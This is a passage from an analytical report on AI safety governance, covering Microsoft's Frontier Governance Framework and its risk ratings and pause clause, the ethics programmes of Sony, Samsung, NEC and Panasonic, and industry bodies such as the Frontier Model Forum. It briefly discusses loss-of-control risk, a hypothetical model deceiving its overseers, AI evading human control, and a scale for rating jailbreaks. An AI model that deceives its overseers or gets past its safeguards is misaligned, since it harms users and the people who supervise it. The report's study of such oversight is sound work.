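If the base model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, one third of that would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times the assumed threshold. Not knowing the figure therefore leads to more screening for the largest models.

Even so, few projects are likely to come near either threshold. One third of the computing used to train MAI-Thinking-1's base model would be enough to train it on about 11 trillion more tokens. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might use ten billion, roughly a thousandth of that. Yet brief training on well-chosen examples can weaken a model's refusals or teach it a specialised skill. The European Commission uses the same one-third ratio to decide when a company that modifies a model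 takes on a developer's duties, and Microsoft links its 2026 revision to new regulation. The rule is more useful for deciding who is legally responsible than for finding dangerous changes.

It also covers only fine-tuning by Microsoft, so customers who retrain MAI models under the licences introduced in November 2026 do not trigger it. Microsoft has promised to reassess a model if a change, such as opening it to fine-tuning, materially alters its risks, but only if the model has already had a deeper assessment.

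### How a model gets its ratings

In the deeper assessment, testers attack the model and measure what it can do in each dangerous field. They record their methods, their assumptions and any doubts about the results. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders, who may test the model directly or only review Microsoft's tests. A review is much weaker because the reviewers cannot try an attack that Microsoft's staff overlooked.

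Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. They can fine-tune the model, improve their prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, matching the resources of a likely attacker. A model that fails at a task when given a simple prompt might succeed for a well-funded group that spends weeks trying.

The ratings then depend on the descriptions below, condensed from Microsoft's thresholds.

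| Rating | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives public information or no answer | Gathers public information but cannot usefully plan or execute an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as coding work that takes a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Automates parts of simple attacks, such as choosing targets | Completes tasks worth a few hours of human work but needs help with complex errors |
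| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with a science education with a known one | Gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks to someone of low to medium skill | Completes tasks worth multiple days and handles complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person | Helps an unskilled person exploit major flaws, or helps experts attack well-defended targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

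Microsoft does not define "meaningful" with a number. If a model raises a science graduate's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the chance has doubled but risen by only five percentage points, and these two descriptions could be used to argue for different ratings. Microsoft defends defining thresholds in words by saying this gives it flexibility while the science is young. Vague risk analysis is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored developers' published rules, found a median score of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation.

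Microsoft may also consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including openly available models. This is reasonable, because withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere for free does little to protect the public. But it makes the rating depend on what competitors release. A model might receive a high rating in January because it gives a graduate help that no other tool offers. If another company releases an open model in June that gives the same help, the added risk from Microsoft's model almost disappears and its rating could fall, even though the model has not changed. If every developer rates models this way, one company's careless release can lead all of them to loosen their limits.

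Loss of control and harmful manipulation are missing from the table because Microsoft has not set thresholds for them. It is still researching how to test for these abilities before release and how much risk to accept. It says the danger of manipulation often depends on the product and setting, and it forbids customers to use its AI services to manipulate people. Admitting the gap is better than inventing a precise-looking threshold, but it means that no test result can earn a high or critical rating in either field. If testers found that a model was deceiving its overseers, the executives would have no agreed threshold for judging the finding. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) nevertheless presents the revision as an update "to address loss of control risks".

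### Rating a model that can work for a day

Suppose Microsoft trains a model that can complete tasks that take a person eight hours. A medium rating covers "a few hours" of work and a high rating begins at "multiple days", so the model falls between the two descriptions.

How the model handles errors might help determine its rating. If it stops and waits for a person whenever a software update breaks one of its tools, it fits the medium description fairly well. If it finds the cause and carries on, it does not fit, because a medium model needs human help with complex errors. But it still does not meet the main test for a high rating, which requires both self-correction and several days' worth of work.

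A model also qualifies for a high rating if it can do "the vast majority of coding tasks" as well as an expert, regardless of how long those tasks are. A model that can handle eight-hour tasks could meet this standard, but the result would depend on which tasks the testers chose and whether they took "vast majority" to mean 80% or 95%.

The thresholds don't specify a required success rate either. A model might complete 90% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 10% of three-day tasks. An evaluator could use the reliable two-hour results to justify a medium rating or the occasional three-day success to justify a high one.

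This uncertainty falls between the medium and high ratings, where the obligations change. Microsoft can release a model rated medium under its ordinary rules, but a high rating brings tighter security, further safeguards and another assessment. The framework does not require the higher rating in cases of doubt, though that would be a simple rule.

### Safeguards and the second rating

When a model receives a high rating, Microsoft first secures its weights. It encrypts them, limits access largely to core research, safety and security staff, and has specialists try to steal them. These measures should stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", but the standard does not extend to foreign intelligence services. For a critical rating, Microsoft expects to need measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, but acknowledges that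 security practices for such models still need work. Refusal training would not help if someone stole the weights, because the thief could remove it.

To reduce the risks of a model in use, Microsoft can train it to refuse unsafe requests, publish guidance on its limits and prohibited uses, watch for abuse, and release it to trusted users first. Microsoft then tests the model again, and its risk ratings must come down to low or medium. Refusals can make a model less useful. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) explains that, in training MAI-Thinking-1, the company treated both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals as defects, weighted by the severity of the possible harm.

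Having a model refuse requests is a suitable safeguard against biological weapons, since few customers have a legitimate reason to ask for help making one. Autonomy is different because customers pay for it. If a coding agent has a high autonomy rating because it works at expert level, Microsoft would have to make it worse at coding or show that restricting its permissions reduces the danger enough. The framework allows such restrictions but does not explain how they would change an autonomy rating.

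Cybersecurity raises a similar difficulty. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes a model that works within MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding software flaws. Together with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model scored 95.95% on a test of producing working attacks on known flaws, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). That score is for the combined system, so we can't infer from it what rating the smaller model would get alone. Microsoft offered the model only to customers it had vetted, through its Foundry platform. Vetting can be a sensible safeguard, but it only limits who can use the model, so it's hard to see how it lowers a rating based on what the model can do.

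### Who decides, and when Microsoft would pause

The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or people they appoint, make the final decision. They receive both sets of ratings and a recommendation, which has to show that safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium, that the model's added benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. They also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do.

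The framework does not name these executives. Microsoft says its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. It also says a board committee hears regularly from the responsible AI team. Internal auditors can examine the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously. All of these people work for Microsoft or sit on its board, and no outsider has to approve a release.

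If Microsoft finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it promises to "pause development and deployment" until its safeguards can address that risk. As in the Seoul text, the promise covers development as well as release and lets the company judge which safeguards are sufficient. The clause does not specify who would order the pause, whether it would cover one model or related projects too, or whether Microsoft would withdraw a model that customers already use. It could in principle apply to loss of control, since it refers to any risk and requires no rating, but someone would first have to conclude that the risk was unacceptable.

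### Models that Microsoft only hosts

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and these seem to fall outside the framework unless Microsoft fine-tunes them heavily. In its passages on loss of control and manipulation, Microsoft says the framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning models built in-house. The screening rule is less clear, because it covers "any model" within the scope of the frontier laws and does not explicitly exempt hosted models, although the surrounding text is about Microsoft's own models.

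Microsoft wants the framework to be "targeted and proportional" and relies on its wider governance programme for the other models it deploys. There is a practical case for this division of work, because OpenAI and Anthropic control the training of their models and have their own safety frameworks. A second full assessment by every cloud host would be slow and expensive.

The drawback is that customers get no second opinion on severe risks. If OpenAI misjudged a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, the framework would not require Microsoft to discover the mistake before selling access. Oddly, an MAI model that codes at expert level would need a high rating and further safeguards, while Microsoft could offer an equally capable OpenAI model without rating it.

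### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The revision widened the framework in some respects and relaxed it in others.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds |
| Models to screen | Those that Microsoft expects to have frontier capabilities or is optimising for them, and any with over 10²⁶ operations of pre-training | Those within the scope of frontier laws, and those Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned |
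| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risks change materially |
| Outside experts | Take part "as appropriate" | Test the model or review internal tests, in ways suited to its risks |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate, when Microsoft adopts them | Within 30 days for material changes |
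| Pause clause | Pause development and deployment | Same wording |

The new screening rule covers more large models because the European threshold is ten times lower than the old one. However, Microsoft no longer promises to screen a small model simply because it expects the model to be unusually capable.

Dropping the deeper six-monthly assessment is easier to defend for a model that has not changed, especially as the screening continues, but attackers can find better ways to misuse an old model. The 2026 version also no longer mentions automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which the 2025 version gave as one possible safeguard.

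Microsoft says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with longer intervals between assessments and new rules on which models to screen, unless the company already worked that way before it changed the text. More reassuringly, Microsoft left its strongest promise, the pause clause, unchanged, even though its new legal obligations gave it an opportunity to rewrite it.

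### The wider responsible AI programme

The framework covers only a few models. For everything else, from image generators to office agents, Microsoft relies on its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal requirements dating from 2019. Microsoft rebuilt the Standard between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and it now has separate chapters for developing AI and for deploying other companies' applications. Its core requirements always apply, while others apply only in certain situations, such as work on frontier models or agents. This lets Microsoft change the rules for agents, for instance, without rewriting the rest.

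Products also need a "Sensitive Use" review if they could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft handled more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, over 30% of them involving agents or similar autonomous features. Over the same period, it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. These figures don't show how often a review changed, delayed or stopped a release.

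The case studies in Microsoft's transparency report show more clearly what a review can do. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Use review. Users now have to approve actions that send or change content unless they have already given permission, and the agent cannot reach data the user could not open. Microsoft released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. Testers first tried the image generator MAI-Image-1 without filters, then added filters and attacked it again. They made the filters more sensitive to images of children, knowing that this would block some harmless requests. In both cases testers could see the failures directly and try again, which is much harder with a severe risk such as a biological attack.

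When Microsoft joined the White House commitments in July 2023, it also made its own promises to publish a yearly transparency report on its responsible AI work, to apply the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST throughout the company, and to argue for a national register of high-risk AI systems. The 2026 report is the third, and it follows NIST's four headings of govern, map, measure and manage. These additional promises improve disclosure and internal organization, but they do not set a level of danger at which Microsoft would have to withhold a model.

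### Outside testing

Microsoft has used more outside testers than the framework requires. It says that over a year it worked with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in fields such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In May 2026 it reached testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies. Their experts can examine how Microsoft's models respond to misuse and to attempts to get past safeguards. Some have national security expertise, which matters because a company may not know which details of an attack are most dangerous.

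Microsoft also works with institutes in Australia and Singapore on the science of testing, according to its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). The American and British agreements matter more for release decisions, though Microsoft says they produce "actionable feedback" and does not mention any power to block a model. If an institute found a serious flaw, Microsoft's executives would still decide what to do about it.

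### Did Microsoft publish ratings for MAI-Thinking-1?

Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, taking care with dangerous or commercially sensitive details. MAI-Thinking-1 is a useful test of this promise because Microsoft built it in-house and sells it for general use. Microsoft released it to selected customers as a private preview on 2 June 2026 and opened it to the public on 12 August.

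The documents a customer would probably read first do not rate the model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations. The August launch post describes how the company trained the model to be safe, and Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers only the training data. In the transparency report, Microsoft lists harmful content, risks from agents and cyber misuse as the main concerns for this model, without rating them.

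If Microsoft published a classification at release, a customer would have to look for it in the technical report. The report has chapters on internal safety tests and on attacks by internal and independent testers, but the Frontier Governance Framework and its ratings do not appear in any of its headings. The model may never have received a classification, because only models that show frontier capabilities get the deeper assessment that produces ratings. Microsoft does not state in the short documents whether it screened the model, so customers cannot tell from them whether the model passed or fell outside the rules.

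The catalogue page, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), sets one practical limit by stating that Microsoft has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted material without human oversight or technical controls. It also makes the customer responsible for securing any tools connected to the model. This is more useful to a buyer than a general assurance of safety, but it leaves part of the safety work to companies that may know much less about the model than Microsoft. Suleyman published the code of conduct on 14 September 2026, too late to affect either stage of this release.

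## How do Sony and other electronics companies take part?

Sony takes part in AI safety governance mainly by reviewing its own products, funding research on bias and defending its music in court. It has made none of the main joint promises that governments have obtained from AI companies since 2023. Samsung has made at least one, but the safety framework it published afterwards contains neither capability thresholds nor a pause clause. NEC and Panasonic have programmes similar to Sony's. All four companies have procedures for catching unfair, intrusive or unreliable products, but little that deals with the severe risks covered by Microsoft's framework. How much this gap matters depends on what the companies allow AI agents to do.

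### Sony's guidelines and committee

In 2017 Sony became the first Japanese company to join the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation in which companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss responsible AI. Sony issued its AI Ethics Guidelines in September 2018, for all executives and employees who use or research AI. Sony slides on the website of Japan's communications ministry list the Partnership's principles and the ministry's guidelines among the texts Sony consulted.

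The guidelines have seven heads:

1. support creative lives and build a better society;
2. engage with stakeholders;
3. provide products and services that people can trust;
4. protect privacy;
5. respect fairness;
6. pursue transparency;
7. develop AI and educate people about it.

These are aims rather than limits. The third covers misuse in general, but none specifically addresses models that help someone make a weapon or that resist human control.

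Sony set up an AI Ethics Committee in 2019 and adopted a policy of assessing all its AI-related products. In 2021 it opened an AI Ethics Office and began the assessments in its electronics business. It carried out more than 100 assessments in 2022, according to slides it prepared for Japan's Cabinet Office. The slides do not show how many AI products Sony had that year or how many assessments led to changes, so the effect of the assessments is unclear. There seems to be no public count for later years.

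### One sensor in an assessment

The IMX500, an image sensor that can run an AI model on the chip, was an early test case for Sony's assessment process. Sony and Microsoft had a joint laboratory for the sensor and worked together on the assessment process. The assessment questions are public, but Sony has not published the sensor's results. A trial in Rome, which used the sensor to find empty parking spaces and help protect pedestrians, illustrates how the questions would apply.

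| Guideline | What assessors ask | What it could mean in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Better society | Is the purpose socially acceptable? | Helping drivers to park probably is; following individuals through the city might not be |
| Stakeholders | Has Sony explained possible harms as well as benefits? | Pedestrians did not buy the product, so someone has to inform them |
| Trusted products | Has Sony prepared for errors, misuse, injuries and security flaws? | Missing a parking space wastes time, but missing a pedestrian could cause an injury |
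| Privacy | Can anyone extract personal data? | Sending out a count of free spaces reveals less than sending pictures |
| Fairness | Does the system treat groups of people differently? | It should detect a wheelchair user as reliably as someone on foot |
| Transparency | Has Sony documented the data and the model, and can it explain a decision? | The city needs to know how often the system fails at night |
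| Education | Do developers and users have the right skills? | City staff need to recognise a faulty reading |

The assessment is part of the quality management system for Sony's electronics and covers planning, development, mass production and sale. It is done alongside existing checks on legal compliance, privacy, security and human rights. Staff in the business units carry it out after taking a training course, so the first reviewers work for the division that wants to sell the product. The AI Ethics Committee ranks above these reviewers. Sony's chief executive names the committee's chair, the chair appoints its members, and the AI Ethics Office serves as its secretariat.

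Sony also asks for a transparency note on the conditions of use and likely errors, a model card on the model's performance, and a data card on where the data came from. Engineers should keep logs that let them trace the cause of an incident. If something goes wrong, Sony expects to explain who was responsible and, where necessary, to apologise and pay compensation.

Sony's review suits a finished product, such as the robot dog aibo, better than a component such as the IMX500 image sensor. Other companies develop AI for the IMX500, and Sony's assessors cannot examine every model that a customer later puts on it. A sensor that passed review for use in parking could later be used to watch demonstrators.

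### Can a review stop a product?

Accounts of the committee's power differ. Nikkei's *Is that artificial intelligence ethical?* (2020) reported that the committee would be able to halt development and that Sony would modify or drop products that failed on ethical grounds. Sony's slides for the Cabinet Office describe a weaker role, in which the committee considers in advance whether a use of AI follows the guidelines, then offers recommendations and support. The slides do not mention a veto or a failing grade. Managers may find it hard to ignore a recommendation from people close to the chief executive, but it is not clear that doing so would break a rule.

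There is no publicly known case of Sony changing or dropping a product because of an assessment, possibly because Sony prefers not to name any. Alice Xiang, then a senior research scientist at Sony AI, the group's research company, told Vanian (2021), in *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future*, that the work could in theory lead Sony to abandon products, but that she did not want to have to "point a finger at someone" in public. Sony was still debating at the time how much of its internal work to share.

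Early reviews would also leave few public traces. Sony has to tell investors about large losses, such as the 44.9 billion yen it booked after its joint venture with Honda cancelled its electric cars in 2026, following a change in Honda's strategy. An idea rejected by a reviewer at the planning stage costs very little and would never appear in the accounts. The lack of known cases in which a review changed or stopped a product is therefore weak evidence that the reviews have no effect. Sony could show whether they do, without naming products, by publishing how many assessments led to a redesign, a delay or a cancellation.

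### What had changed by 2026

The guidelines still applied in June 2026, when Sony filed its annual securities report (*有価証券報告書*). According to Sony AI (2025), Xiang had become global head of AI ethics, responsible for AI ethics governance in all of Sony's business units. This remit is wider than that of the original assessments. Sony had planned to begin with electronics and then move on to finance and entertainment. It spun off most of its finance business in October 2025, so entertainment is now the main test of the planned expansion.

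Sony is using more AI in games and video production. Its game studios use AI tools for software development, quality assurance, 3D modelling and animation, and it is testing generative AI in video production with the entertainment company Bandai Namco. Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, says AI will not replace artists. It is unclear whether game and film projects now go through the same staged assessment as its cameras.

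AI has become less prominent among Sony's human rights priorities. In 2020, Sony chose the responsible development and use of technology as one of three priority areas. In the year to March 2026, it replaced all three with the rights and safety of people who use its products, content and services; the health of people who do creative work; and fair conditions for workers in its supply chain. The first area would still cover a camera that treats users unfairly, but AI is no longer listed by name. Sony also adopted a rule that sets out each business unit's responsibilities for finding and reducing human rights risks. Regular checks under this rule could do more for users than a separate technology priority, if they cover AI.

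### FHIBE, a test for bias

Sony's best-known contribution to research on responsible AI is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025. Sony AI describes it as the first publicly available, globally diverse and consent-based set of human images for measuring bias across many computer vision tasks. It contains just over 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from more than 80 countries. The participants gave explicit consent and were paid, according to AllMind AI, a news service for investors. Researchers have often built such collections by copying pictures from the web without asking the people in them.

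To use the benchmark, a developer runs a model on the photographs and compares its errors between groups. Suppose a face detector finds 98 of 100 faces in one group and 90 of 100 in another. It misses faces in the second group five times as often, which its average of 94% doesn't show. Detailed notes on each photograph help researchers look for the cause. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and linked this to a greater variety of hairstyles among them. A developer who knows this can collect pictures with more varied hairstyles, which is more useful than just adding more photographs of women.

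The subject is close to Sony's business, since the company makes image sensors and Xiang's team had already been studying racial bias in systems that use them. A public benchmark also lets outsiders test Sony's claims and competitors improve their products without repeating the expensive work of finding and paying participants.

FHIBE is small, however. It includes nearly 2,000 people from more than 80 countries, an average of about 25 per country, which is too few for reliable conclusions about, say, older women in one of them. The participants also knew that their photographs were for research, so a good score does not guarantee good results from a security camera that films strangers in poor light. A model can also be equally accurate for everyone and still be used for a harmful purpose, such as tracking a government's opponents. FHIBE measures one kind of ordinary harm well, but it cannot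 test for severe risks such as help with a cyberattack.

### Sony's music and the AI companies

Sony has been much more combative as an owner of creative works. Sony Music has sued Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs from written instructions, alleging that they copied its recordings without permission. It filed a second suit against Udio on 20 July 2026, over more than 30,000 recordings. On 18 September, Sony Music and Universal Music filed a second suit against Suno, over 60,202 recordings, according to The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026). By then, Sony was the only major record company without a licensing deal with either service.

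The sums at stake could be very large. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies. If a court counted every recording in the Suno case as a separate work and awarded the maximum, the total would be:

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.0 billion

Courts rarely go that far, but the possibility gives Sony a strong position in any negotiation over licences.

Five days after filing the Suno case, Sony Music joined the Alliance for Responsible Innovation in the Arts & Media (ARIAM), which until then had no members from the music business. The coalition dates from June 2026, and its members include Disney, the BBC, Adobe and The New York Times. Its head, Victoria Furniss, a former Netflix and Warner Bros. executive, wants AI companies to design their products responsibly from the start to protect copyright holders and consumers, especially children. She has said ARIAM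 does not aim to slow AI development. Kevin Kelleher, Sony Music's chief operating officer, presented licensing partnerships as the foundation of good AI policy.

The lawsuits mainly defend commercial interests. If Suno had to pay for every recording, Sony and its artists would gain, but the model would be just as able to deceive or injure people. A model trained on pirated songs may also do no harm beyond the copying.

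Some of the rules that rights holders want would protect other people too. If developers had to keep records of their training data, outside testers could search them for private information or gaps that cause bias. A ban on imitating a singer's voice without consent would protect the singer's income and also protect fans from fraud. These measures count as safety governance because people other than the rights holder would want them even if no licence fee were involved. ARIAM's work on children could count for the same reason, but by September 2026 ARIAM had announced only meetings and an annual summit.

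Sony has been consistent about consent in that it paid people for their photographs and expects AI companies to pay for its songs. It has been less demanding as a customer of AI developers. Hirano and Oba describe rules for protecting Sony's internal data when its employees use AI models, but do not mention any requirement that the models' developers have licensed their training material.

### What Sony has not joined

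Sony understandably did not join the White House and Seoul pledges, since most of their duties apply to frontier developers. It is harder to explain why Sony did not answer the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire in the first round, because the questions cover matters it already deals with. Its answers would let readers compare it directly with Fujitsu and NEC, which did report.

Sony has instead worked with bodies that write general principles. Fujita's *Sony Group AI Ethics Activity* lists the Cabinet Office's councils on human-centred AI and AI strategy, the communications ministry, the business federation Keidanren and the OECD. Sony also took part in a group on AI and pandemics at the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts. A company can use such work to influence the guidelines that a government later expects everyone to follow, without promising to withhold any of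 its own products.

### Samsung's framework

Samsung chose differently. It is among the original signatories in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which called for a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework*, a five-page document, covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Its central procedure has four phases:

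1. Testers and developers identify possible threats and plan the evaluation.
2. The testers assess the model's risks, choose public benchmarks and design attacks.
3. They compare the model with others and attack it in an isolated environment, by hand and with automated tools.
4. The developers correct the weaknesses, for example by retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

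Samsung's testing is a sensible way to find faults in a phone assistant. The benchmarks cover toxic language, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and the second test checks that the developers have made the repairs. But Samsung does not say what result would be unacceptable or promise to stop if repairs fail. The closest it comes to a pause clause is letting the development team decide whether to switch to a safer model.

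Samsung may not have been trying to meet the stricter promise. Its web page *AI Ethics*, updated in June 2026, presents the framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge, the looser of the two texts. The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* reports that LG's AI research arm also signed that pledge, in which companies promised to cooperate with AI safety institutes. Someone who knew only that Samsung had signed in Seoul and then published a "safety framework" could easily assume it had rules like Microsoft's.

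Samsung does more internally than its short framework suggests. Its AI Governance Council brings together the AI strategy, research and compliance teams and refers important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. All employees have had to take AI ethics training since 2024. Samsung's safety checks for generative AI also cover "dangerous information". The company does not define the term, but it could include instructions for making a weapon.

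### NEC and Panasonic

A survey of members' work by JEITA (2026), Japan's electronics industry association, shows that the Japanese programmes have a lot in common. Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi each group their principles under seven headings, and safety, privacy and fairness recur throughout the survey. The programmes differ mostly in who does the checking.

| Company | Who oversees AI | When checks take place | Outside involvement |
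|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | AI Ethics Committee, whose chair the chief executive names | From planning to sale | Advice from experts; no outside approval |
| Samsung | AI Governance Council and a committee under the chief executive | During development and after repairs | Certification of its home appliance division's AI management |
| NEC | AI Governance Officer, board of directors and risk committee | Planning and proposal, design and development, operation and maintenance | Advisory council of outside experts |
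| Panasonic | AI Ethics Committee and staff in each operating company | Risk checks at development sites | Unclear |

NEC's programme has two advantages over Sony's. It has a standing council of outside experts, and its checks continue after a system goes into use, when many problems first appear. NEC also follows agile governance, an approach from Japan's economy ministry in which a company keeps revising its rules as laws, technology and public expectations change. The council can only advise, however, so NEC's managers make the decisions.

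Panasonic has run a system for identifying ethical risks in its products since 2022, according to its *AI Ethics*. For "extremely high-risk" projects, Panasonic's committee proposes countermeasures and then helps the operating company carry them out, according to the *Sustainability Data Book 2026* (2026). The steps Panasonic describes do not include cancelling a project, so this approach assumes that every such project can go ahead with the right safeguards.

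### Do deployers need rules for severe risk?

There is a good argument that companies that deploy other developers' models, such as Sony, need not test them for severe risks that come from what a model knows, because the testing would add a lot of cost and little safety. These companies have no frontier models of their own to guard or withhold. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon takes rare expertise, and the developer should already have done it. Sony would have to repeat the work for each of the more than 130 models its employees can use. Even if Sony found and blocked a dangerous model, an attacker could get the same one from another supplier.

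Agents weaken this argument, because the danger also depends on what a deployer lets the model do. Hirano and Oba describe Sony's plans for agents shared across the group, agents for single teams and personal agents for employees. The plans include tools that let non-specialists build their own agents. Sony says in its securities report that wider use of AI by the company and its partners could create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. It also warns that attackers could use its connected products against other people.

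Samsung is moving in the same direction. Paul Cheun, technology chief of its consumer device division, spoke of entering "the era of Agentic AI" in Samsung's announcement of its 2025 AI forum. On the forum's first day, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned about AI that evades human control, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Younghyun Jeon*.

An ordinary model could cause a severe event through household appliances. Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent adjust 10 million air conditioners to save electricity, and each uses one kilowatt. If a mistake or an intruder makes the agent switch them all on at once, demand rises by 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, which could cause blackouts across a region. The model would need no knowledge of weapons and might score well on every benchmark for bias and truthfulness. Reviewing a single air conditioner would probably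 not reveal the problem, because the danger comes from controlling so many together.

Deployers therefore need some rules for severe risk, but they do not need to copy Microsoft's framework. A manufacturer could limit how many devices an agent may change at once, require a person to approve larger changes, and keep a way to disconnect the agent without the developer's help. Samsung's testers already look for possible threats at the planning stage, and they could extend that work from one model to the whole network of devices. Companies as large as Sony and Samsung could also refuse to buy models from developers that do not publish their test results for severe risks. A developer would find it harder to ignore a customer with 50,000 registered users than a complaint from one household.

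## Through which industry bodies do companies work together?

Companies work together on AI safety in three main kinds of body, none of which can stop a member from releasing a model. They discuss responsible AI with campaign groups and academics in mixed forums such as the Partnership on AI. The leading developers exchange information about dangerous capabilities through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. In technical standards groups, engineers agree on common methods, such as how to record where a photograph came from. Microsoft takes part in all three. Sony belongs to the Partnership and helps run the standards group for photographs, but it is not a member of the Forum, which does most of the joint work on severe risk.

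The table compares four of these industry bodies. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. SC 42 is the AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | C2PA | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 2016 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, 2021 | ISO and IEC, 2017 |
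| Members | More than 100 companies, universities and non-profit groups | The founders, Amazon and Meta | Technology, camera and media companies | National standards bodies |
| Main condition | Support for general principles | Frontier capability and published safety rules | A membership agreement with patent terms | Companies take part through their national body |
| Money | Gifts from foundations and companies | Members' fees | Members' fees | National bodies; employers pay their own experts |
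| Who decides | A board split equally between companies and non-profit groups | A board of members' representatives | A steering committee of members | National bodies, with one vote each |
| Microsoft | Founder | Founder | Founder; steering committee | Holds certificates for some products |
| Sony | Member | Not a member | Steering committee | No clear public role |

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. No single partner can dictate its conclusions, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Money from foundations makes it less dependent on corporate donors. In May 2026 it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a joint philanthropic fund (Partnership on AI, 2026).

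Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a paper on documenting the impacts of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. The paper encourages developers to keep monitoring a model after release, for instance by sharing information on how people use it and by reporting incidents. Deployers such as Sony could contribute a lot to this work because they see failures that the developer may never hear about. But partners commit only to general principles, so a developer can welcome the paper without publishing anything.

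Microsoft helped lead the Partnership on AI from the start. Its two interim co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman, then at DeepMind and now at Microsoft. Sony has been a member since 2017. Its clearest link to the Partnership is Alice Xiang, who led the Partnership's fairness research before she moved to Sony and worked on the FHIBE benchmark. The Partnership says it added 13 partners and a European committee in 2025.

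### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a business association funded by its members and overseen by their representatives, according to its *Our mission*. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models widely available for at least 12 months. This definition suits Microsoft, because a company that stays a few months behind the leaders should still be able to build a model that outperforms those from a year ago.

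The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires applicants to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of frontier models, show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Sony would probably not qualify, because its AI guidelines do not deal with severe risks.

The Forum still had only six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, spoke to a subcommittee of the US Congress. xAI, Nvidia and DeepSeek were not members, though xAI and Nvidia later signed the White House accord. Meserole testified that the Forum had set aside more than $10 million for AI security research and testing (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Microsoft works on cybersecurity benchmarks through the Forum, according to IT Brief UK.

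In November 2026 the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Ferreira (2026) explains in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the scale resembles the system security engineers use to rate software flaws. A shared scale would help a company decide what to fix first, since a jailbreak that gives anyone reliable help with a nerve agent is more urgent than one that produces a single rude answer.

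### How members share a dangerous finding

All the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It could apply if, for example, testers at Anthropic found a prompt that made their model explain how to produce a pathogen and suspected that it worked on other companies' models.

1. Anthropic checks that the finding fits one of three categories. These are vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a high degree of autonomy.
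2. Anthropic decides whether to share the finding. The agreement is voluntary.
3. If it shares, it uses the Forum's confidential system, which aims to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law.
4. The companies that receive the finding may use it only for safety and security.

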